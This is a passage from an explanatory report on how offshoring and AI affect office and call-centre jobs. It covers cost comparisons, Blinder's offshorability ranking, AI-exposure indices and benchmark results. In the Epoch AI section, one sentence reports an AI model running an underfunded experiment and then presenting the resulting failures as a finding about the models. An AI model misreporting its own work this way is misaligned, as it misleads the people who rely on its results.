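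A price per minute also leaves out the calls that AI fails to resolve. Suppose a five-minute call costs 70 rupees with a human agent and 32.50 rupees with AI. The firm tries AI on every call, and an agent starts again whenever the AI fails. This saves money only if the AI resolves more than 46 per cent of the calls. Passing difficult calls to an agent early can lower that threshold. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hands a case to a human agent when its confidence is low.

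AI may not stay cheaper than offshore labour. Ravindran and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved case by 2030, as data centres become more expensive and vendors stop subsidising their prices. At 20 rupees a minute, $3 pays for almost 13 minutes with an Indian agent, compared with about seven minutes with an American agent whose seat costs $26 an hour, as in the earlier example. A ten-minute call would then cost least with an Indian agent, more with AI and most with an American agent, the same order as in the example of $14, $20 and $30.

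The forecast is hard to reconcile with the recent fall in the price of AI. It could still be right if vendors charge far less than their costs, or if firms give AI longer and more complicated cases that need more computing.

### How much the AI knows and whether it works alone

Comparing prices task by task leaves out how AI might change the kind of work that each country does. Ide and Talamàs study this with a model in which people try to solve problems of varying difficulty. "Workers" handle the routine ones and pass the rest to more knowledgeable "solvers". One solver can support n workers:

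n = 1/(h(1 − z))

Here z is the share of problems that workers solve by themselves, and h is the time a solver spends on each question divided by the time a worker spends on each problem. If agents in Manila settle 80 per cent of their calls, and a specialist in the United States spends half as long on each remaining question as an agent spends on a call, one specialist can support ten agents.

*The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) applies this to a world with two regions. Before AI, the advanced economy specialises in solving difficult problems and the emerging economy in routine work. *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026), a summary from IESE, the business school where both economists work, gives the example of American companies that moved call centres to the Philippines and India but kept their research laboratories at home. Ide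 and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same knowledge and can do anything a person with that knowledge can do. They assume that all the computers running these agents are in the advanced economy.

A basic AI can solve about the same problems as the agents in Manila, so the best American specialists supervise AI agents instead of them. Some of the more knowledgeable people in Manila move up to solve problems for their colleagues. The advanced economy exports less problem-solving and may even start to import it.

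If the AI is sophisticated enough to do the specialists' work, the advanced economy has many more problem solvers, both human and AI, and they need people to handle the routine work. More of that work then goes to the emerging economy, which strengthens the existing pattern of offshoring. Talamàs (2026), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, concludes that basic AI reduces offshoring and sophisticated AI increases it.

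The other important property is autonomy. Autonomous AI can do routine work by itself, while non-autonomous AI can only advise a person who does it. In the model, advice helps the least knowledgeable people most, because they can solve harder problems without having to compete with the AI for their own work. This fits the finding that an AI assistant helped less skilled support agents more than experienced ones. Autonomous AI leads to more total output, but it benefits the most knowledgeable people most, because they can use it for their routine work. Basic autonomous AI can harm the least knowledgeable.

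A worldwide restriction on AI autonomy would therefore shift the gains towards lower-skilled workers. Restricting it only in the emerging economy would help them little and would harm the most knowledgeable people there. A Philippine ban, for example, would not stop an American company from answering its calls with AI that runs in Virginia.

In this model, offshoring gives firms access to people who know different amounts, some of whom can become solvers, while AI adds a very large number of agents with identical knowledge. Whether an AI counts as basic depends on the country, because the same system may match routine workers in an advanced economy and specialists in a developing one.

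The prediction that sophisticated AI increases offshoring is weakest for call centres. In the model, an AI agent always has other productive work to do, so using it for routine tasks takes it away from that work. But a company receives a limited number of calls. If AI can handle both routine and difficult calls for less than a worker in Manila costs, the company has no reason to keep the worker for the routine ones.

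### How offshoring changes what people invent

Offshoring can also affect which technologies firms develop. *Offshoring and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Gancia and Zilibotti, 2015) models firms in "the West" that choose whether to develop products made by skilled or unskilled workers. They can move unskilled production to "the East" for a one-off cost, though each unit may take more labour there.

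Easier offshoring has two opposite effects on the incentive to invent technologies for skilled rather than unskilled workers. The price effect is that low-skill products become cheaper relative to high-skill ones, which makes inventing technologies for skilled workers more profitable. The market-size effect is that workers in the East can now use technologies for unskilled workers too, which gives those technologies a larger market.

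If firms can replace one task with another more easily than they can replace skilled with unskilled work, the price effect outweighs the market-size effect while offshoring is rare and the wage gap between West and East is wide. As offshoring spreads, wages in the East rise and the gap narrows, until the market-size effect becomes stronger. Wage inequality in the West therefore first rises and then falls. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the real wages of unskilled Americans fell sharply in the 1980s and stabilised in the late 1990s and 2000s. This fits the model, but the model leaves out other causes, such as changes in the number of skilled workers.

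Cheap assembly in Asia may have made it profitable for Apple to launch more versions of the iPod, creating work for engineers and designers in the United States. Without offshoring, Apple might have designed iPods that needed less unskilled labour to make. Cheap foreign labour may therefore also delay automation by giving firms less reason to invent labour-saving machines.

In the model, offshoring and innovation are substitutes in the short run and complements in the long run. When offshoring becomes easier, firms first spend their money on moving existing production, so innovation stops for a while before resuming. But the innovations in the model are new products for people to make, so this result does not establish that offshoring complements automation, which replaces workers.

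The basic model also assumes that only unskilled work can move, which doesn't describe software development well. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to skilled tasks and find that easier offshoring then tends to increase wage inequality in every country.

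## Which jobs can be sent abroad, and which have gone?

Alan Blinder, an economist at Princeton, found that skill makes little difference to whether a job can move abroad. His 2007 paper, *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, ranked 817 American occupations by how easily people in other countries could do the work. Computer programmers and data entry clerks tied for first.

### Blinder's ranking

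Blinder wanted to know whether people have to do a job at a set place, and whether doing it from far away lowers the quality of the work. He and a research assistant read each occupation's description in O*NET, a database of what American workers do, and used three questions to sort the occupations.

They first asked whether the worker has to be at a particular place in the United States, as a dentist or a farmer does. If so, they classed the job as highly non-offshorable. If not, they asked whether the worker has to be near colleagues or equipment. An editor doesn't, so they classed that job as highly offshorable. For jobs that do require it, such as factory work, they asked whether the whole workplace could move abroad, as a clothing factory can but an oil field can't.

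| Category | Score | Occupations | Workers in 2004 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | 76–100 | 59 | 8.2 million | Programmers, telemarketers, bookkeeping clerks |
| Offshorable | 51–75 | 151 | 20.7 million | Accountants, software engineers, most factory workers |
| Non-offshorable | 26–50 | 74 | 8.8 million | Travel agents, shipping clerks, oil field workers |
| Highly non-offshorable | 0–25 | 533 | 92.6 million | Child care workers, nurses, taxi drivers |

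The scores only rank occupations. Programmers and data entry clerks score 100, telemarketers 95 and child care workers 0, but a score of 100 does not mean that a job is twice as likely to be sent abroad as one that scores 50.

The top two categories contain 28.9 million jobs, or 22.2 per cent of the total. Blinder thought this figure too low, because it leaves out travel agents and file clerks, who both score 50. Including every job that scores at least 37 raises the share to 25.6 per cent, and adding the whole "non-offshorable" category raises it to 29. His best guess was that 26 to 29 per cent of American jobs were offshorable or would become so within a decade or two. He assumed that communications would keep improving, but without breakthroughs such as lifelike holograms of professors.

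Factory work makes up a large part of these estimates. Production occupations account for about 9 million of the 28.9 million jobs on Blinder's list. The remaining jobs, about 20 million or 15 per cent of American employment, are mostly in office and technical work.

Customer-service representatives were hard to classify because some work by telephone and others travel to meet customers. Blinder arbitrarily put a quarter of them in each category, which excludes about a million of them from the 22 per cent estimate. Including them would add less than one percentage point.

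To check his scores, Blinder hired a human resources professional to score the jobs independently. They agreed on whether a job could be offshored at all for 587 of 799 occupations, or 73 per cent, although Blinder puts it at roughly 80. If both had sorted the occupations at random, in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 52 per cent. Among the jobs both thought could move, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Any single occupation's place in the ranking is therefore a rough guess.

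Blinder also ranked occupations with a formula based on O*NET's ratings of how much each job involves selling, caring for others and dealing with the public. This ranking was worse than his own, and the correlation between the two was 0.16. The formula placed telemarketers 208th out of 259 occupations because their work is selling to people, and it could not take into account that they do it by telephone.

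### Skill, pay and what "offshorable" means

Blinder found almost no link between an occupation's offshorability and its workers' skill. Offshorability had a correlation of 0.08 with education and 0.01 with wages. Mathematicians and actuaries scored about as high on offshorability as telephone operators.

These correlations cover only the 291 occupations to which Blinder gave individual scores. They leave out more than 500 that he thought had to stay in the United States, including surgeons and janitors. They therefore show that skill does little to protect a job that could conceivably move, but not whether workers in such jobs are more or less skilled than workers in the jobs that have to stay.

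After Blinder adjusted for education, the most offshorable jobs, those that scored 86 or more, paid about 14 per cent less than the least offshorable jobs on the list. He suggested that the threat of foreign competition might already be holding down pay. The evidence for this is thin, because none of the other groups differed clearly in pay from the least offshorable one, and billing clerks may earn less than other people with the same schooling for reasons unrelated to offshoring.

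Blinder did not predict that a quarter of American jobs would leave. In a later column, he compared services with manufacturing, where nearly every job is offshorable. Manufacturing employed 30 to 35 per cent of American workers around 1960 and still employed nearly 10 per cent about fifty years later. Offshoring caused only part of that fall, because factories also learned to make more with fewer people.

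### Other measures

Estimates of the offshorable share of American jobs range from 11 to 38 per cent. Bardhan and Kroll reached 11 per cent in 2003 by counting only occupations in which firms had already moved some work abroad or planned to. The measures below use a longer time horizon or were designed to answer a different question.

| Measure | Question | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Blinder | Could someone abroad do this work with little loss of quality? | 22–29% |
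| Jensen and Kletzer | Do people in this occupation cluster in a few places? | 38% |
| Blinder and Krueger | What do individual workers report about their own jobs? | About 25% |
| Dingel and Neiman | Could the same worker do the whole job from home? | 37% |

Jensen and Kletzer's 2006 method relies on where Americans work. Every town needs hairdressers, so they are spread out much like the population. If the workers in an occupation cluster in a few cities, they must be serving customers elsewhere, which suggests that they can sell their services over a distance.

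Blinder called the approach clever but thought some of its results were plainly wrong. In a related ranking by Kletzer, lawyers and judges were 96 per cent tradable, just below programmers, while data entry clerks were 7 per cent tradable. Data entry clerks probably scored so low because firms all over the country employed their own, but that doesn't show that the work had to be done locally. Lawyers serve clients in other cities, but those clients live under much the same laws. The method measures trade within one country, so it misses the barriers that matter most between countries.

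Jobs with the same title can differ a great deal, so Blinder and Krueger asked workers directly about theirs. In the summer of 2008 they interviewed a random sample of American workers by telephone and classified each job in three ways. Professional coders judged it from the worker's description, the worker answered a single question about face-to-face contact and physical presence, and Blinder and Krueger built an index from several more detailed questions. By each method, about 25 per cent of jobs could be sent abroad. The methods agreed on only 70 to 80 per cent of individual jobs, so the total is more certain than which jobs it includes.

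The survey also found that more educated workers held somewhat more offshorable jobs. It found few clear effects of offshorability on wages or the chance of a layoff, which is another reason to doubt the 14 per cent pay gap.

Dingel and Neiman estimated in 2020, when the pandemic had closed offices, that 37 per cent of jobs can be done from home. They included kindergarten teachers, who can in principle teach by video, but Blinder put them in his bottom category for offshorability. He gave welders an offshorability score of 70 because the factory can move abroad, even though welders can't work from home. Without factory jobs, his lowest estimate of the share of jobs that could be offshored falls to about 15 per cent, well under half of Dingel and Neiman's figure.

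Much of the remaining gap exists because offshoring changes who does the work. In *Telemigration and development*, Baldwin and Dingel (2021) point out that the pandemic estimate concerns the same person doing the same job from home. Offshoring requires someone in another country who can do the job equally well. Baldwin and Dingel use "telemigration" to mean working from home when home is abroad.

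Jobs that people can do from home can still be hard to send abroad, because they tend to depend on language and social skills. O*NET rates the importance of English at 4.96 out of 5 for public relations specialists, the highest score of any occupation. Persuasion scores 4.25 for sales engineers and 1.66 for mathematical technicians. People in all three jobs can work from home, but an American company would find it much easier to replace the mathematical technician with someone in Hanoi.

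### What happened to the jobs on the list

Twelve years after Blinder's paper, Ozimek checked whether the jobs Blinder ranked as easiest to move abroad had disappeared (*Overboard on Offshore Fears*, 2019). He matched Blinder's scores to census data on 414 occupations and found no relation between an occupation's score and its job growth over the previous decade. The result held when he gave larger occupations more weight and when he excluded those Blinder had thought impossible to move.

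Ozimek's evidence suggests that offshorable occupations grew about as fast as others, which counts against a warning from Blinder. In 2007 the government's job projections were unrelated to his ranking of occupations by offshorability, and he warned that the offshorable ones might grow more slowly than projected.

The share of Americans who worked at home rose from 3.3 per cent in 2000 to 5.2 per cent in 2017, and it rose most in the occupations Blinder had scored as most offshorable. Blinder seems to have been right about which jobs people could do from a distance. Ozimek concluded that firms had mostly used the new technology to let Americans work remotely instead of hiring abroad.

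Ozimek's data cannot establish that much. Suppose demand for programming grows by 30 per cent in a decade, and a tenth of the work that would have been done in America goes to India. American programming jobs still grow by 17 per cent. If demand for plumbing grows by 17 per cent and no plumbing moves, the two occupations look the same in his comparison, even though offshoring has taken a tenth of the programming jobs. This problem affects the list because cheaper computing and communications can increase the demand for programmers while making them easier to replace from abroad.

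Ozimek also worked for Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers that benefits if people think well of remote work. As further reassurance, he reported that American clients on Upwork hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other country. Most of the work could still have gone abroad, as most mobile app development did on the platform that Brinatti and colleagues studied.

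### What imported services did to jobs at home

A better test compares industries that bought more services from abroad with industries that bought fewer. *Does Service Offshoring Lead to Job Losses?* (Amiti and Wei, 2009) did this for American manufacturing from 1992 to 2000. Nobody had recorded how much each industry imported, so Amiti and Wei estimated it. In 2000 business services made up about 12 per cent of the average manufacturer's inputs, and the United States imported about 2.2 per cent of the business services it used. Multiplying these shares puts imported business services at about 0.3 per cent of the average manufacturer's inputs.

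Amiti and Wei found that growth in imported services reduced manufacturing employment by about 0.4 per cent when they divided manufacturing into 450 industries, but they found no effect when they divided it into 96. They think jobs lost in one narrow industry reappeared in a similar one.

Amiti and Wei's method could hide larger effects because they had to assume that every industry imported the same share of its business services. A manufacturer that hired only local accountants therefore looks the same as one that sent its accounts to Bangalore. Their data also end in 2000, before most of the growth in India's back offices.

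In an earlier paper, *Service Offshoring and Productivity*, Amiti and Wei (2006) estimated that service offshoring accounted for around 10 per cent of the growth in labour productivity in American manufacturing over the same years. If that is right, the productivity effect may explain why so few jobs disappeared. But 10 per cent is a lot to attribute to such a small share of inputs, and firms that bought services abroad may have been improving in other ways too.

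A small overall change can include large changes in particular occupations. Crinò (2007), in *Service Offshoring and White-Collar Employment*, studied 58 white-collar occupations across 144 American industries from 1997 to 2002. He estimated how employment in each occupation responded to imports of services, then calculated what employment would have been in 2002 if those imports had stayed at their 1997 level.

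| White-collar workers | Effect of the rise in service offshoring on employment |
|---|---|
| High-skilled (typically a bachelor's degree or more) | +2.0% |
| Medium-skilled | −0.1% |
| Low-skilled | −0.4% |

Occupations that Crinò classed as tradable lost jobs to offshoring at every skill level, while complex work that had to be done on site tended to gain them. This is consistent with Blinder's finding about skill, because some highly skilled jobs can move, but many others become more valuable when a firm saves money on routine work. Crinò also defined tradable work more narrowly than Blinder, requiring it to be routine as well as easy to deliver from a distance. The later published version, Crinò (2010), extends the data to 2006 and also finds that service offshoring favours skilled workers.

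The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Crinò estimated that imported services made up 2.6 per cent of manufacturers' inputs in 1997, while Amiti and Wei, trying to measure the same thing, put the share at 0.23 per cent. The two measures cover different kinds of services and divide imports among industries differently, but a tenfold gap shows that researchers knew little about what firms were buying.

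Job counts for an occupation also don't show what happens to the people who leave it. A programmer who loses a job to someone in Bangalore may become a project manager or take worse-paid work as a technician. Liu and Trefler's study of America's service trade with China and India, *A Sorted Tale of Globalization* (2011), therefore includes a model of how workers choose occupations. They write that this trade made American workers compete for the first time with educated but poorly paid workers abroad.

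In Britain, services offshoring seems to have raised local employment. *The Spillover Effect of Services Offshoring on Local Labour Markets* (Magli, 2022) combines records of firms' service imports from 2000 to 2015 with the firms' locations and industries. When firms in one industry and area imported 10 per cent more services, employment there rose by about 1.4 per cent and average wages by 0.6 per cent.

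Growing firms may import more of everything, so Magli looked outside Britain for a source of change in service imports. She used the increase in services that France, Germany, Ireland and the United States sold to Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Firms growing in Britain could hardly have caused that increase, but the improvements in technology behind it would also have made it easier for British firms to import services.

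Employment rose both at firms that imported services and at neighbouring firms that didn't, but average wages rose at the neighbours and fell at the importers. Magli attributes the gains to links between firms, since a company that cuts its costs can expand and buy more from local suppliers. Workers with more education gained the most.

Magli's result has little bearing on moving a call centre to India. Most of Britain's trade in services was with other rich countries, and her method relies on services that rich countries sell. When a British carmaker hires German engineers, that counts as offshoring, even though they are not cheap. She also left out trade between related companies, so work that a British bank sends to its own office in Hyderabad doesn't appear in her data.

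*The Effects of Offshoring on Domestic Workers*, a working paper from the US International Trade Commission, concludes that most studies find offshoring has either no net effect on employment at home or a mildly negative one. It adds that offshoring services has generally been better for workers at home than offshoring the production of materials.

### How much more work could move

Baldwin and Dingel tried to estimate how many jobs would move if working across borders became easier. They used the gravity equation, which economists have long used to predict how much two countries trade. In a simplified form it is

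V = kYE/D^0.707

V is the value of business services that one country sells to another. Y measures how much the seller can supply, E is how much the buyer spends on such services, and D is the distance between them. Everything else that affects trade, such as a shared language, goes into k. Baldwin and Dingel estimated the exponent from trade among the G20 countries between 2005 and 2019.

They then calculated that exports of business services would rise by 18 per cent if distance mattered less, as though every country were 25 per cent closer. For a company in California, that would make Bangalore about as far away as Taipei is now.

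Dividing spending on these services by local wages gives an estimate of the jobs it supports. The United States bought about $11 billion of them from India in 2019. At about $4,500 a year for an Indian technician, that would pay 2.38 million people, and an 18 per cent increase would add 420,000. Even if each of those 420,000 replaced one American, the loss would equal only 1.5 per cent of the 28.9 million jobs in Blinder's lowest estimate.

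Some of the arithmetic is rough. The equation gives a rise of about 23 per cent for a 25 per cent cut in distance, which would raise the estimate to about 540,000 jobs. But the calculation also treats all the money as wages, which makes the estimate too high, because the price of a service also covers offices, computers and profit. Neither correction changes the conclusion that the number is small.

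The choice of scenario matters more. Exports of these services from India and China each grew by 12 per cent a year between 2005 and 2019, or almost fivefold. At that rate, exports rise by 18 per cent in about a year and a half. Much of the growth came from the supply of trained workers and competent firms in both countries, which a scenario that changes only distance leaves out.

Baldwin and Dingel also doubt whether the gravity equation suits this kind of work. In that equation, cutting distance by 1 per cent always raises trade by about 0.7 per cent, so a small change can never have a large effect. They sketch another model in which a modest fall in the cost of trading services greatly increases exports from low-wage countries, with no matching rise in exports from rich ones. This could happen if many tasks were almost worth offshoring, as in the earlier example where every task took 2.4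 hours abroad and all moved at once. Nobody has shown which model is closer to the truth.

### Where offshoring could go next

Firms that have learned to manage remote staff have already done part of what offshoring requires, because they have put their records online and worked out how to supervise and train people from a distance. Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, tracked the spread of remote work in nearly 600 million job advertisements from five English-speaking countries. The share of American advertisements that offered remote work at least one day a week rose from about 3.5 per cent in 2019 to between 9 and 10 per cent in June 2026. In Britain it rose from about 2 per cent to nearly 17 per cent.

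The advertisements show that whether people could do a job remotely is a poor guide to whether employers let them. In occupations that Dingel and Neiman thought people could do entirely from home, on average only 16 per cent of American advertisements in 2025 offered any remote work. Kindergarten teaching had one of the lowest shares of any occupation, because teachers had found teaching by video exhausting and schools stopped it as soon as they could. About a third of advertisements for travel agents offered remote work, although Dingel and Neiman had classed the job as impossible to do from home and Blinder had given it a score of only 50.

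Most of these jobs will stay in the country for now. Hansen and colleagues count a job as remote even if the employee must come to the office four days a week, and they believe that such hybrid jobs are more common than fully remote ones. Someone who must come to the office every week can't do the job from abroad. Fully remote jobs are probably most common in computing, where a lot of work has already gone abroad.

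Legal work had the highest share of remote job advertisements in 2025, up 4.7-fold since 2019. It will probably move abroad more slowly than that suggests, because remote lawyers still need to know American law.

Business and financial work seems more likely to move abroad. Remote advertisements for it grew 3.6-fold over the same period, and many of the jobs rank high on Blinder's list. Insurance underwriters score 85, financial analysts 76 and accountants 72. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks, at 84, were the largest occupation in his top category, with 1.8 million workers in 2004. Accounting rules differ between countries, but someone abroad can learn them, and the work doesn't require appearing in an American court.

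A bank has reason not to give confidential accounts to a contractor, but it can send them to a captive centre abroad, where its own employees work on its own systems. The bank has to pay for the office and its managers, so captive centres suit large firms with a steady flow of work. A company that needs only three bookkeepers would have to use a contractor or hire freelancers.

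## Which office and call-centre jobs can software do?

Bookkeeping ranks high on Blinder's list of jobs that could go abroad, and it also meets the best-known test of what computers can do. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that a computer can take over a task if a programmer can write it down as explicit steps. They called such tasks routine, and their examples included record-keeping and much of a bank teller's work. They expected computers to help people with legal writing, medical diagnosis and selling rather than replace those people, because nobody could write down the steps for these tasks.

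The rule fitted the period from 1960 to 1998 well. Where employers adopted computers, routine work shrank, and analytical and interpersonal work grew.

Machine learning can do a task without a programmer writing out the steps. Suppose a customer writes, "You took the money again after I left." A programmer could never list every way customers might complain about being charged after they cancelled. A machine-learning system learns from thousands of messages that staff have already sorted, until it sorts new ones in much the same way. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, can often do this without any examples from the firm.

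These systems improve fastest where a computer can check the result. A model can practise on millions of programming problems because a test shows at once whether each program works. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that this kind of training is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. In customer service, a firm may need months to learn whether its reply to a complaint kept the customer.

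### The 47 per cent figure

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne tried to take machine learning into account in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels, using nine O*NET ratings of what each job requires, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. The claim that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation comes from this paper, which counted an occupation as high risk if its probability was above 70 per cent.

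The nine ratings represented three kinds of ability that Frey and Osborne thought would be hard to automate: perception and manipulation, such as using one's fingers in a cramped space; creative intelligence, which includes originality; and social intelligence, which includes persuading, negotiating and caring for people. They estimated a 99 per cent probability of automation for telemarketers and data entry clerks, whose jobs scored low on all three. The probability was 55 per cent for customer-service representatives and 48 per cent for computer programmers.

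Frey and Osborne estimated what would become technically possible, "perhaps" within a decade or two, and did not consider whether automation would be profitable. They also judged whether each occupation as a whole could be automated. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) instead used individual workers' survey answers about the tasks they did, and estimated that only 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk.

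Creativity has held up least well as a bottleneck to automation, since language models now write and draw. Frey and Osborne also found that badly paid jobs were most at risk, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared newer measures of exposure to AI and found that better-paid occupations tend to score higher.

### Scoring one occupation

Most current scores follow a method that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues used in *GPTs are GPTs* (2024). They took the list of tasks for each occupation and asked whether a language model could halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do so by itself, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 if it couldn't. The occupation's score is the weighted average

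E = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where r is the rating of each task and w is its weight, such as its share of working time. The table applies this to a customer-service representative, with invented ratings and weights.

| Task | Rating | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to customers about orders, bills and complaints | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Write a record of each conversation | 1 | 20% | 0.20 |
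| Check complaints against account records | 0.5 | 15% | 0.075 |
| Adjust bills and issue refunds | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Inspect goods that customers bring back | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **0.575** |

The total depends heavily on how much the raters think a model can help with the conversations. The score would rise to 0.825 if they decided a model could handle them by itself, and fall to 0.325 if they thought it couldn't help at all.

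An average also ignores how the tasks fit together. Suppose settling a dispute takes ten steps and software gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If any mistake spoils the result, and mistakes are independent, the software settles only 60 per cent of disputes correctly. Every step would look highly exposed, but the firm would still need someone to catch the mistakes in the other 40 per cent.

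### Where the measures disagree

Researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, published a refined index in 2025 of how far AI could automate different jobs. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built it. They began with 29,753 tasks from Polish occupational data and asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed the answers, and a model trained on the results predicted scores for the remaining tasks. Clerical jobs scored highest, with data entry clerks at the top.

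In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, looked at what people already use the company's AI model, Claude, to do at work. They gave more weight to tasks that Claude does alone than to tasks in which it assists someone. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at about 75 per cent of their work, followed by customer-service representatives. Data entry clerks were at 67 per cent.

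The newest of these measures also lets a task's score differ between countries. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a language model to rate 18,797 tasks in 124 economies. A task counted as exposed in a country if current AI, ordinary software or physical machines could take over a meaningful share of it there at acceptable quality and cost. The share of exposed tasks ranged from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China.

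| Measure | What raises a job's score | Office jobs that score high |
|---|---|---|
| ILO, 2025 | People judge that generative AI could do its tasks | Clerks, especially data entry clerks |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | People already use Claude for its tasks | Programmers, then customer-service representatives |
| Garg and colleagues | Technology could take over its tasks at local costs | Clerks, even in poor countries, joined by professional and IT staff in richer ones |

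Programmers probably lead the usage measure partly because they were quick to adopt Claude. A bank clerk's employer may take years to connect an AI system to its accounts, and if it buys one from a competitor of Anthropic, Anthropic's data won't include the work. Usage is better evidence than opinion that software can help with a task, but low usage is weak evidence that it can't.

Whether software can do a task depends partly on local conditions, which make the most difference in the poorest economies. Processing payments to suppliers, for example, is easier to automate where invoices and approvals are already digital. If Garg and colleagues had applied their American ratings everywhere, they would have counted 43 per cent of task ratings in low-income countries as exposed when local conditions suggested otherwise, compared with under 7 per cent in high-income countries.

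In one survey, country-specific ratings predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed ratings did in 11 of the 12 countries, which is some evidence that they are accurate. But a second AI model agreed with the first only 75 per cent of the time on whether a task was exposed, and both could make the same mistakes. The ratings are therefore more reliable for whole groups of jobs than for single tasks.

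Simple software, such as scripts and fixed business rules, can do more than half of the tasks exposed to automation in low-income countries and about a quarter in high-income ones. A clerk's job can therefore be open to automation even where AI is too expensive or unreliable.

### What AI can finish

Tests of whole tasks avoid some of the guesswork in exposure scores. In 2024, Yao and colleagues at Sierra, which sells customer-service AI, introduced a test for customer service called *τ-bench*. They gave a model a company's policies and access to its order records, while a second model played the customer. To pass, the first model had to leave the records in the right state, for example by refunding the correct order. The best model that year passed fewer than half of the tasks.

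In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 model passed 98.7 per cent of the telecommunications tasks in a successor to this test and 82 per cent of the retail ones. A centre with 10,000 contacts a day would have 130 failures a day at the first rate and 1,800 at the second. Real customers may also be harder to serve than simulated ones, because they mumble, leave out facts and sometimes lie. Still, these results suggest that AI can now settle many ordinary requests when the policy is clear and the records are complete.

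Freelance projects are much harder for software. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on paid work such as architecture, video and data analysis, and compared the results with professionals' work. The research group Epoch AI, also under the title *Remote Labor Index*, reports that the test has 240 projects, which took people more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's.

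The best agent passed 2.5 per cent of the projects when the test came out in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Stronger models have appeared since, so the current rate is probably higher.

Even a success rate of 15.8 per cent may not save a client money. The average project cost about $583 when a professional did it, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150. If a client tried the AI first on every project and it spent the full $150, the client would save an average of about $92 in professionals' fees, for a net loss of about $58 per project. The AI would have to succeed on about 26 per cent of projects for the client to break even, before counting the time someone spends checking its work. A client who could tell in advance which projects suited the AI would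 save money at a much lower overall success rate.

Checking adds to the cost of using AI, because AI cannot yet judge this work reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9 per cent of the projects by GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, while people accepted 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was misshapen, which someone could notice only by opening the 3D file.

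AI progress looks faster in software. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures it with a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as how long people need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, from around an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

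That does not mean a model can replace a programmer for three days. A success rate of 50 per cent is too low for most work that nobody checks, and METR's tasks have results that are easy to verify. When the testers asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The time horizon is also a poor guide to other office work, since longer jobs among the freelance projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones.

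Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October 2026 the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on a budget so small that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models.

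Epoch AI tested six newer models in November. Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that none of them met the standard for employees on any task, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. Epoch had already dropped the task of making basic charts from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

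### Why a high score need not mean fewer jobs

The effect on jobs depends on what happens to the time that software saves. If the customer-service representative's score of 0.575 is taken at face value, and software halves the time needed for that share of the work, each contact takes about 29 per cent less time. This means 71 people can do the work of 100, so employment falls unless the number of contacts grows by more than 40 per cent.

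Automation's effect on wages and employment also depends on which tasks remain. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, both of whom lost many tasks to computers after 1980. Computers took over the simpler parts of accounting, such as arithmetic, and left the clerks with work that needed more knowledge. Their wages rose, but there were fewer of them. Inventory clerks lost some of their more skilled tasks, so more people could do the job, and their numbers grew while their wages fell.

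Software could raise or lower the skill that call-centre work requires. If it resets passwords and answers billing questions, the remaining agents handle disputes, and the firm needs fewer but more capable people. If it guides a new agent through settling a dispute, many more people can do the job, including people abroad. Two firms with the same exposure score could therefore hire very differently.

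Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for freelance skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 per cent in online labour markets, while demand for AI-related work rose. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from that conclusion. Translators who lose work may also not be able to do the new projects.

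### Young workers in the payroll records

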